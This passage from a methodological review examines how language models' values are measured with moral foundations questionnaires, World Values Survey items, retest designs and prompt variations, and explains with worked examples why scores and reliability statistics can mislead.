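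Shao and colleagues tried each item up to five times but got no usable answer for 27% of loyalty items and 22% of purity items, both of which belong to the binding foundations. They averaged the remaining answers. One loyalty item asks whether the respondent is proud of their country's history, which an AI system might well call inapplicable. If a model gives no usable answer to that item but rates betrayal of a group as relevant, its loyalty score covers a narrower concern than a person's.

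### Does the profile show a liberal model?

People often take high care and fairness scores with a low purity score as the mark of a liberal. The idea goes back to *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), which reports four studies. Liberals in these studies endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally.

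However, the order alone is weak evidence, because it is common among people in general. In the Norwegian sample, the binding foundations scored 5 to 7 points below care and fairness on a scale from 6 to 36, or roughly one point per item. Atari and colleagues surveyed 19 nations with the MFQ-2, and either equality or purity scored lowest in each. Liberals stand out by the size of the gap, and a researcher can judge the size of a model's gap only by comparing it with that of people who answered the same items.

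*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, November 2025) makes a similar comparison without using the MFQ. Kirgis asked 21 models from six developers, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenarios for a 2015 study. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity) less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty, and more capable models were generally further from the human ratings.

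That is better evidence of a liberal slant than the order of foundations, but there are other possible explanations. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. This fits some of the scenarios, such as one in which an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. A model that puts honesty first would judge him leniently, whatever its politics. The foundations also related to one another differently than the theory predicts. Across models, ratings for the binding foundations rose and fell together, as expected, but care correlated only weakly with fairness and strongly with authority and sanctity.

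A low purity score is a particularly poor sign of liberalism. When Atari and colleagues predicted right-wing ideology from all six MFQ-2 scores, purity had a coefficient of only 0.13, compared with 0.55 for authority and −0.57 for equality. Purity was much more closely related to religion. Muslims had an average purity score of 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. So a model with a low purity score resembles a secular person at least as much as a liberal one.

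Aksoy's models usually ranked equality last, so they don't look at all left-wing if equality is the clearest sign of left-wing views. *All Things Being Equal* found, in two samples of 1,499 Americans each, that concern for equity consistently predicted political leaning, while proportionality did so in only one sample. The models' ranking of equality is not enough to call them conservative, because most human samples rank it low too, and someone can support equal rights without wanting everyone to earn the same.

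Measures more direct than the MFQ suggest that models lean liberal. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on political traits during role-played scenarios and found averages of 16.4 out of 20 for liberal traits and 9.34 for conservative ones. Egalitarianism scored 16.96 and deference to authority 6.14. Current models are probably somewhat liberal by American standards, but the usual MFQ profile adds little evidence for this without a suitable human comparison.

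### What the human samples allow

A human sample can show that a model scored higher on care than the people in that sample did. Claiming that it scored higher than conservatives or Americans in general requires a sample that represents those groups. Abdulhai and colleagues used samples of volunteers on research websites and Korean students earning course credit, and they acknowledge that the data are old enough to reflect a different political climate. Shao and colleagues had no human comparison for the MFQ, so their results show which foundations a model scores higher on, but not whether any score would be unusual for a person.

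Whether a model scores higher or lower than people can depend on which country the people come from. GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.35 on purity in English, well above the Irish average of 2.51 but well below the Nigerian average of 3.80. Both groups answered in English. Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing purity scores across nations, because people from different countries respond to some of the items differently even when their overall concern for purity is similar.

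Pooling countries can hide large errors. Aksoy compared the models with 100 randomly chosen people for each of six languages and found no significant difference between GPT-4o-mini and people on loyalty overall. But the model scored too high in Japanese, averaging 3.61 compared with 2.66 for Japanese respondents. It scored too low in Arabic, averaging 3.68 compared with national averages of 4.02 to 4.42 in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall comparison.

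GPT-4o-mini's answers varied much less across 100 runs than answers vary among people. Its care scores in English had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.64 to 0.79 in the five English-language samples that Atari and colleagues collected. A model with so little variation could match the human average exactly and still reproduce almost none of the disagreement among people, which moral foundations theory set out to explain.

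## World Values Survey items

The World Values Survey (WVS) offers better data for comparing models with people than the moral-foundations studies that use students or volunteers, or no human sample. A network of social scientists has run the survey since 1981, using a common questionnaire and nationally representative samples in almost 100 countries. Interviewers ask most of the questions face to face, and each national team translates the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. Most work on language models uses the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, so it compares new models with what people said several years ago.

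The seventh wave of the WVS has 290 items, by the count in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), on subjects as different as happiness, trust, religion and political participation. The answer formats differ too. Among the items that *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) lists, the importance of family is rated from 1 to 4, state of health from 1 to 5, and freedom of choice and control over one's life from 1 to 10. A researcher can rescale all of these to run from 0 to 1, but the scores still don't form a single ranking of values, as those from a Schwartz questionnaire do. Someone who scores 0.9 on family and 0.6 on freedom has not put family above freedom, because respondents rate how much family matters to them but how much freedom they have.

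### Importance ratings, forced choices and attitudes

In the items closest to a Schwartz questionnaire, respondents rate how important areas of life such as family, friends and religion are to them, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Sorting the ratings gives a ranking with many ties, because the scale has only four points. The ranking is also of areas of life rather than values, so two people can both rate friends as very important, one because they value excitement and the other because they value loyalty.

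Small wording changes made for language models can alter what these items measure. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, replaced "your life" with "human life" to reduce refusals. A model can answer the new version with a view about people in general, without stating its own priorities.

The postmaterialism items sort people into the "materialists" and "post-materialists" that Schwartz discussed. Respondents pick the most important and second most important of four goals for their country: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. This is a true ranking, since a respondent can't put everything first, but it ranks goals for a country, and the usual scoring discards much of the order. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) describes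 an index from 1 to 3 that depends on how many of the two chosen goals are post-materialist (more say and free speech). Eight of the 12 possible ordered pairs contain one goal of each kind and get a 2, so someone who puts order first and free speech second has the same score as someone who puts free speech first and prices second.

In another item, respondents choose, but do not rank, up to five qualities that children should learn at home, such as independence, obedience or religious faith. Daryani and colleagues showed models the whole list at once, because models rating each quality separately would not have had to choose among them.

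Many other items measure attitudes. One asks whether employers should give priority to people of the country over immigrants when jobs are scarce, with five options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Someone might agree because of concern for security, loyalty to neighbours, or a particular theory about wages. Researchers therefore have to interpret which value lies behind the respondent's position on the policy.

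### Comparing answers with those of countries

Researchers can avoid that interpretation by asking only whose answers a model's answers resemble. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset for this, GlobalOpinionQA. Of its 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 come from the WVS and the rest from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes.

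"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" (Durmus et al., 2023) compares one chat model from Anthropic with people in different countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. For each question, it compares the probability the model assigned to each option with the share of people in a country who chose that option. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, averaged over the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

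The averages hide large differences on some questions. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues also caution that the surveys have limited validity for language models because they were designed for people.

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement that has four answer options. A model that always answers "agree" then gets a similarity of 0, the same as a model that always answers "strongly disagree". Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the answers are on the scale. It would give the first model a similarity of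 0.67 and the second a similarity of 0.

Liu and colleagues compared models' answers to 144 questions with those of people in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt. With China, where its developer is based, it scored 0.817 when the questions were in English. Liu and colleagues had the models give a percentage for each option, so the answers may be closer to estimates of public opinion than to the models' own views.

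None of these scores shows how a model ranks values. Two models could have the same similarity score for the United States even if one gives more religious answers than Americans do and the other gives less religious ones.

### The Inglehart-Welzel axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed a map that shows the direction in which values differ. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance of religion, national pride and obedience to authority. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation and quality of life).

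Researchers usually place a model among countries using ten measures: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, the postmaterialism index, and an index based on the child-qualities item. A later version of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) did this for five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024, which clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

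*Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that the map comes from a factor analysis of national averages, so its axes describe how societies differ. Happiness is on the survival/self-expression axis because happier societies tend to be more tolerant and participatory. A model that answers that it is very happy therefore moves towards self-expression, although it has said nothing about its priorities. The coordinates also don't rank the two axes against each other, so a position of (3, 1) doesn't mean that a model cares three times as much about self-expression as about secularism.

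The coordinates are also imprecise. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tried to assign coordinates to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. The ten models they could place, including those from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expression half. The other two refused to answer some items. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused those on homosexuality and abortion.

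Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries. Nguyen and Ahmad then added up the variation in each model's answers across repeated runs and across rewordings, and divided the total by the variation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 42% of the cases they could score, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences they wanted to measure. The postmaterialism index, the only one of the ten measures that uses a true ranking, had the second-highest typical ratio, making it one of the least reliable. Models do seem to lean towards self-expression, but the exact position of any one model seems uncertain.

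Other studies use the same items to test what a model knows about a population rather than what it says it values. Daryani and colleagues, for example, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models answer for named countries.

### Translating items into Schwartz values

To rank values from WVS answers, a researcher has to decide which value each item measures. Zhang and colleagues did this in September 2026 with 242 items and Schwartz's ten values. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) labelled each item with the values it seemed to involve, and a majority vote settled the labels. Zhang and colleagues then scored the answers from 0 to 1 and combined the items for each value.

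Their example shows how unreliable the first step is. All five models assigned the item on the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which covers concern for friends, seems a much more natural choice. Stimulation and conformity are also on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. An answer of "very important" adds 1.00 to the total for each value, and "rather important" adds 0.66, so the item can hardly separate two values that conflict in Schwartz's theory.

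Zhang and colleagues treat unanimity among the five models as a sign of high confidence. But the models probably learned from much of the same text and could share the same mistakes, so their agreement is evidence that the labels are reliable, not that they are valid. The study also went on to measure the values of four of these five models. Labels from psychologists, or a check against the answers of people who had completed both the WVS and a Schwartz questionnaire, would be more convincing.

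The mapping also assumes that items are equally easy to endorse. Almost everyone says family is very important, while far fewer people approve of a contested policy. A value with many easy items will rank high for nearly every respondent. Centring doesn't fix this, because it leaves the order of the values unchanged.

The resulting rankings conflict with those from other instruments. The top three values in the human baseline are universalism, power and conformity, whereas Schwartz's own questionnaires usually put power last. Stimulation ranks first for nine of the 12 closed-source models in the main results, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Value Compass put it among the lowest values. The high rankings for power and stimulation are probably artifacts of the WVS-based method rather than values that the other instruments missed.

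Some of this could come from errors in the scoring or reporting. The text describes the largest group of human respondents as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table lists that group's top values as power, universalism and conformity. The formula for models allows an item to lower a value's score, so preferring native workers could reduce universalism. The formula for human respondents is a plain average, which doesn't allow this. If Zhang and colleagues applied both formulas as written, the human and model scores are not directly comparable.

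### How the method changes the result

Even without a mapping, a researcher has to choose how to prompt the model, how to generate its answers and how to compare them with people's. Libovický varied all three in a study published in February 2026. The study tested Llama 3 8B, a 7B Mistral model, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are all small and by now old, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

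Libovický gave language models 143 World Values Survey (WVS) questions in English, German and Czech, and compared the answers with data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. He prompted the models either for a number only or for a step-by-step justification before the number (chain-of-thought prompting). The models generated answers either by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, or by sampling. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire, and Libovický treated each one as one respondent.

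The simplest comparison is the mean squared difference. It rescales every question to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's average answer and the population's, and averages the squares over all questions. Between the United States and the United Kingdom it is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran, the two countries furthest apart, it is 0.069. These are the differences between the models and the United States, with English prompts:

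| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Justification first, greedy | Justification first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Mistral is either about as close to Americans as Czechs are or much further from them than Iranians are, depending on the method. With greedy decoding, Qwen is the closest of the four models when it gives only a number and the furthest when it justifies its answer first.

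Sampling brought the models closer to Americans in every row, partly because greedy decoding always picks the most likely answer. If 60% of people answer 1 on a four-point scale and 40% answer 4, the average is 2.2. A model with exactly the same probabilities would answer 1 every time under greedy decoding, while the average of many samples would approach 2.2. Libovický found that the mean squared difference takes about 100 samples to stabilize, but most earlier studies that reported their number of samples used between one and ten.

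Asking for a justification had a less consistent effect. Libovický recommends combining it with sampling, which gave the best match for three of the models, but for EuroLLM it raised the difference from 0.059 to 0.125.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Libovický also computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the full distributions of answers to each question and is 0 when they are identical. When Llama gave only numbers, sampling moved its answers closer to Americans' by mean squared difference, which fell from 0.098 to 0.073, but further away by divergence, which rose from 1.71 to 2.99.

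### Answers that go together

Both measures take one question at a time, so they miss how answers are related. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's *self-correlation distance* measures whether a model's answers go together in the same way as people's. Here is an invented example with four people and four runs of a model, each rating their agreement with those two statements from 1 to 4:

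| Respondent or run | People: religion | People: mothers | Model: religion | Model: mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Every column contains each answer once and averages 2.5, so the mean squared difference and the divergence are both 0. But the correlation between the two questions is 0.6 for the people and 1 for the model. The self-correlation distance compares two square tables, one for each group, that list the correlations between all pairs of questions. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Each pair appears twice in a table, so the distance here is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. Libovický's figures for 143 questions appear to use further scaling, so they are comparable with one another but not with this example.

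Distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. With English prompts, every model was at least 1.17 from the United States. Mistral had the closest averages when it justified its answers and sampled them, but its distance was 1.62 because its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's. Under the same method, Llama's averages were less close but its distance was smaller, at 1.29. However, Llama's distance from China was as low as 0.93 with English prompts, which is within the human range.

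A model can therefore match a country's average answers while its individual runs resemble stereotypes of the people there more than the people themselves. Asking the questions in a single conversation may have contributed to this, though people also answer in one interview. It is also debatable whether repeated runs of one model are comparable to different people.

### Distance from a population and order of priorities

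A WVS result is most useful as a comparison with people who answered the same items. Suppose a researcher has mapped some items to benevolence and others to universalism, with these invented scores:

| | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Population average | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Across each row, both the model and the population appear to put benevolence first, perhaps only because the benevolence items are easy to endorse. Down each column, the model is slightly below the population average on benevolence and well above it on universalism. The column comparison is safer because the items are the same in both rows, but it still depends on the prompt and the decoding method, and it doesn't show that universalism is the model's highest priority.

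The importance ratings and the forced choices come closest to giving an order of priorities. A model that repeatedly puts free speech above fighting rising prices has expressed a preference between them, which can be read without mapping answers to values. But this covers only four national goals, and a model's choice between them gives little evidence of how it would rank honesty, achievement or care for others.

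## Test-retest reliability: giving the same questionnaire again

Psychologists check how stable a person's values are by giving the same questionnaire again some weeks later. With a language model, a retest can mean sending the same prompt to the same version a second later, to the same version months later, or to the model that replaced it. Researchers have called all three test-retest reliability, although they measure different things.

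### What each kind of repetition can show

Repeating one prompt on one version of a model shows how much the answers vary because of random sampling. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this the model's response variance. Researchers can use it to work out how precisely they have estimated the average answer to that exact prompt. Repeating the prompt can't show stability over time, because every run uses the same unchanged model.

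Test-retest results for models are hard to compare with those for people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) measured "test-retest reliability" in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and two other models as the variance of their personality scores over 100 independent runs, and found much more variation than in people who retook the test. But people can remember their earlier answers, which a model can't do across independent runs, so the comparison doesn't show that the models' traits are less stable.

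Repeating the questionnaire later on the same hosted version can reveal unannounced changes by the developer. If nothing has changed, the repeat is just more resampling. Lin recommends using the developer's programming interface (API), where a researcher can request an exact version, because chat websites may add memory or custom instructions. Some research software stores replies and returns them when the same request is sent again, which would make any model look perfectly reliable.

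Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave seven models personality questionnaires on two dates. The two sets of answers agreed more for Llama 3 and GPT-4o than for GPT-4 and Gemini, and agreement also varied by questionnaire. Sampling alone may cause low agreement between dates, so a researcher who wants to detect a change needs many runs on each date.

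A successor model is a different respondent, so its ranking can differ from its predecessor's even if both rankings are perfectly reliable. If the two agree, the developer has probably trained similar models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) concludes that evidence of reliability from one version does not apply to the next. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, a period that included a change of version, and found no significant difference in its average personality scores. This is mild evidence that the two versions were similar, but the study could have missed a real difference.

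### Identical answers at temperature zero

At temperature 0, a model almost always picks its most probable answer, so repeated runs agree almost perfectly. This agreement is weak evidence of validity, because a model that answered 4 to every item would also give the same answers each time, but those answers would not rank any value above another.

Temperature 0 can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model answers each benevolence item with a 5 in 55% of samples and a 4 in the rest, and each security item with a 5 in 45% of samples and a 4 in the rest. The averages are 4.55 and 4.45, nearly a tie. At temperature 0, the model answers 5 to every benevolence item and 4 to every security item, so the gap grows to a full point. Repeating the questionnaire at temperature 0 won't show how close the two values were.

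Even at temperature 0, a model isn't guaranteed to repeat its answers. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at that setting produced 80 different completions. The completions varied because of how the server grouped requests together, which users of a hosted model can't control.

### Retest figures for people

In the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), Schwartz reports two studies of students who took the PVQ twice. Students in Israel took it two weeks apart, and the correlations between the two occasions averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. Students in Germany took it six weeks apart, and the correlations averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.62 for benevolence to 0.82 for achievement. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites an average test-retest correlation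 of 0.65 for the SVS.

These figures measure rank-order stability, which can't be calculated for a single model. A closer comparison is ipsative stability, or how consistently one person ranks their own values over time. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) correlated each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020, for 1,599 Dutch people. The average correlation was 0.61 and the median was 0.70. A model could easily exceed these figures across runs made on one afternoon, but its values would not have had 12 years to change.

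People's value profiles are stable partly because most people rank values in a similar order. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, the average correlation between a teenager's earlier and later profiles was 0.66, but only 0.45 for what was distinctive about each teenager. Most models also rank values in a similar order, which raises the correlations between one model's runs in the same way.

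### Seven hundred runs of GPT-4o-mini

In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince (2026) gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used temperature 1, gender-neutral items and the prompt from Hadar-Shoval and colleagues that asks what personality the model's creators intended. They first collected 700 runs to find out how many they needed.

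After every ten runs, they recalculated the average score for each value to see how far it had moved. For the four values they plotted, the averages settled by about 150 to 200 runs. This is a weak test, because ten more runs can hardly move an average over 200 runs, whether or not it is accurate. They also measured the standard error, which is more informative because it estimates how far the average is likely to be from its long-run value. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. It fell below about 0.03 by 300 runs, and they adopted 300 runs as their default.

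The prompt asked for ratings from 1 to 6, but the reported averages range from 0.00 to 5.00, so the answers must have been recoded to run from 0 to 5. This doesn't affect the ranking, but comparing these averages with those of another PVQ-RR study requires adding 1 to them first.

They then compared five ways of presenting the items, with 300 runs of each. They treated a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.60 as acceptable. The last column gives the average for societal security, one of the 19 values, on the 0–5 scale:

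| Presentation | Scales with alpha of at least 0.60, out of 19 | Societal security |
|---|---|---|
| One item per call | 0 | 1.71 |
| All items in one prompt, standard order | 16 | 2.79 |
| All items in one prompt, shuffled | 13 | 3.07 |
| One conversation, standard order | 15 | 4.28 |
| One conversation, shuffled | 15 | 3.37 |

The zero in the first row results from how alpha works, and would have appeared however coherent the model's values were. Hyland and colleagues instead took it as confirmation that a model needs surrounding context to reason coherently about values, and used a single prompt with the standard order from then on.

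### Why alpha fails on repeated runs

For a scale with k items, Cronbach's alpha is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

The variances are normally calculated across people. Someone who cares a lot about security tends to rate all the security items high, and someone who cares little tends to rate them all low. The total score then varies more than it would if the items were unrelated, which makes the fraction small and alpha high. If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0.

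Hyland and colleagues calculated alpha across runs of one model instead of across people. Here is an invented example with three items for one value and four runs:

| Run | Separate calls: items 1, 2, 3 | One prompt: items 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |

With either method, each item gets a 5 half the time and has a variance of 0.25, so the item variances add up to 0.75. With separate calls, the totals are 15, 13, 13 and 13. Their variance is also 0.75, so alpha is 0. With one prompt, the totals are 15, 15, 12 and 12. Their variance is 2.25, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 0.75/2.25) = 1.

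The average rating is 4.5 with one prompt and with separate calls, but the value's score is less stable with one prompt. It switches between 5 and 4 with one prompt, while with separate calls it is 5 once and 4.33 three times. If individual answers vary by the same amount, a higher alpha means that the value's score varies more from run to run.

With separate calls, a "run" is only a label that the researcher puts on 57 unrelated requests. Swapping the answers to an item between runs would lose no information, so nothing makes the items vary together. With three items and 300 runs, alpha should vary around zero by chance, with a standard error of about 0.1. The 19 alphas that Hyland and colleagues found with separate calls ranged from −0.14 to 0.13, which is roughly what chance would produce.

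The ranking from those calls was far from random, even though the answers were given without context. When the values are ranked by their reported averages, the Spearman correlation between separate calls and the single prompt is about 0.85. Both rankings have the same five values at the top and the two power values at the bottom. But presentation affects some values a lot. Societal security ranks 15th with separate calls, 14th with a single prompt and joint fifth in a conversation in the standard order.

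Hyland and colleagues also point to the wide spread of scores with separate calls, such as a standard deviation of 1.65 for the value "face". But the average of three independent answers on a 0–5 scale can't have a standard deviation above 1.44, so the 1.65 must include differences between the items. If a model always answers 0, 1 and 4 to three items, its answers differ between items, but the value's score is the same every time.

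Alpha also fails when a model consistently gives the highest rating. If every answer is a 5 on the 0–5 scale, all the variances are zero and alpha is undefined, as it was for tolerance in the conversation with the standard order. If an occasional 4 appears at random, the items still don't vary together, so alpha is close to 0. This is why, with the single prompt in standard order, the only three scales below 0.60 were the three with the highest averages: concern for others (5.00), tolerance (4.95) and dependability (4.88). Concern for others, where the answers varied least, had the lowest alpha (−0.01).

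Correlations between repeated answers have a similar weakness. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, repeated answers matched exactly 70.5% of the time but correlated at only 0.55 once the answers to each item had been standardised. When models mostly agree on an item, their repeated answers will often match even though there is little variation to correlate.

High alphas from a single prompt may partly reflect the influence of earlier answers, since an early 4 can make later 4s more likely. Lin warns that very high consistency may mean that a model is fitting its answers to earlier ones rather than answering each item independently. Hyland and colleagues suggest presenting related items together because alphas fell when they shuffled the order. That might raise alpha, but it would also make it easier for the model to copy its earlier answers. Switching to McDonald's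 omega, which Lin generally prefers to alpha, wouldn't solve this problem, since omega also depends on items varying together.

Alpha makes more sense when the respondents differ, as the four chatbots tested by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues did. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes studies that treat one model as a population by varying its prompts or personas. Hyland and colleagues later created 20 personas, each of which either prized or rejected one of Schwartz's ten values, and the scores moved in the intended direction compared with a neutral persona. An alpha calculated across those personas would at least reflect differences that the questionnaire is supposed to detect, although the prompts created those differences.

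### Temperature, gendered wording and model version

Hyland and colleagues also changed one setting at a time and compared 300 runs with the original 300. At temperature 0.5, the averages of 8 of the 19 values differed significantly from those at temperature 1, compared with 3 values at 0.7 and 2 at 1.5. The average standard deviation rose steadily with temperature, from 0.41 at 0.5 to 0.63 at 1.5.

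Temperature can change the average answer as well as the spread, because a lower temperature makes the most probable answers more probable. If a model gives a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40% at temperature 1, the average is 4.40. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, giving about 69% and 31%, so the average falls to 4.31. Two studies that use different temperatures can therefore get different averages from the same model, however many runs they collect.

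Feminine wording changed 8 values significantly and masculine wording changed 5. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the model may associate different answers with men and women, or that the differences may be partly random. Randomness is unlikely to explain the largest effects. Both gendered versions lowered the score for dominance, with t values of −8.23 and −11.54, so a simple contrast between men and women doesn't explain that drop. The neutral wording may be the reason. One neutral item, "It is important to care for nature", doesn't describe a person, so the model may have been rating a general claim instead of a portrait.

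Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest effect, with significant differences on 14 values. This supports treating each model version as a separate respondent. But with 300 runs per model and a standard deviation of 0.5, a difference of about 0.13 points is enough to be significant, and a change that small might not affect the ranking.

### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on how close the values are. Suppose two values have independent scores that each vary between runs with standard deviation s, and their averages differ by d. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero after roughly

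n = 2 × (1.96 × s / d)² runs.

If s is 0.5, detecting a gap of 0.5 between two average scores takes about 8 runs, and detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 190. In the single-prompt results from Hyland and colleagues, societal security averaged 2.79 and stimulation 2.78. Separating them would take about 19,000 runs, so it would be more sensible to call them tied.

Lin suggests doing 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or continuing until the confidence interval for a score is narrow enough, such as ±0.2 on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that takes about 24 runs. So 300 runs are more than enough to estimate most averages, but may not be enough to order the values in the middle of the ranking.

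More runs also can't correct for an unrepresentative prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, because repetition reduces sampling noise but not other sources of error. After a few dozen runs, varying the prompt is usually more useful than repeating it.

### Measuring the stability of the ranking

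Since the result of interest is a ranking, a researcher should check whether the ranking itself repeats. These invented scores come from three runs on the original 1–6 scale, with each run's ranks in brackets:

| Value | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.33 (2) | 5.67 (1) | 5.67 (1.5) | 5.56 |
| Universalism | 5.67 (1) | 5.33 (2) | 5.67 (1.5) | 5.56 |
| Self-direction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (4) | 4.67 (3) | 4.56 |
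| Security | 4.00 (4) | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (4) | 4.33 |
| Power | 1.33 (5) | 1.00 (5) | 1.33 (5) | 1.22 |

Benevolence and universalism tie for first in run 3, so each gets a rank of 1.5. The shortcut formula for Spearman's ρ assumes there are no ties, but the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks handles them correctly. It gives 0.80 for runs 1 and 2, 0.97 for runs 1 and 3, and 0.87 for runs 2 and 3, an average of 0.88. This average is the figure to report in place of alpha. It describes how closely the ranking from one run matches the ranking from another. A ranking based on scores averaged across the runs will usually be more stable.

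The correlation doesn't show which positions are uncertain, so each rank also needs an interval. One way to estimate it is to draw three runs at random from the three, allowing repeats, then average them and rank the values again. Of the 27 equally likely draws, self-direction is above security in 20, below it in 4 and tied in 3. Benevolence is above universalism in 10, below it in 10 and tied in 7. Power is always last. A real study would use many more runs, repeat the draw thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each value's ranks.

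The report should then say that benevolence and universalism are tied for first, self-direction is probably ahead of security, and power is last. Printing a strict order from 1 to 5 would hide the tie. Reporting the average correlation between this model's runs and other models' runs would also help. If that is also 0.88, the model's ranking is stable, but its runs are, on average, as similar to other models' runs as they are to each other.

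## Prompt sensitivity: wording, answer order, response format and language

A model can give the same answers every time under one prompt and very different ones after a small edit to it. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B the PVQ-40 ten times, and it never changed an answer. After edits such as typos, paraphrases and rearranged options, it kept only about 21% of its original answers, compared with about 17% expected from picking at random among six options.

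A model shows prompt sensitivity when its answers change after edits to the prompt that should not matter, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning. The term doesn't cover deliberate steering with prompts written to change a ranking, like the six that Tang, Pan and colleagues designed for *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*.

### Scores, values and models

An edit can change the scores, the order of values within a model (a loss of ipsative stability), or the order of models on a value (a loss of rank-order stability). The scores can also change while both orders stay the same. In this invented example, each cell gives an average rating on the 1–6 scale under the original prompt and then under a reworded one:

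| Model | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.6 → 5.0 | 4.2 → 3.8 | 1.6 → 1.4 |
| Y | 5.2 → 4.7 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 2.4 → 2.1 |

Every score fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but benevolence still ranks first and power last for both models. X still scores higher than Y on benevolence and lower on security and power.

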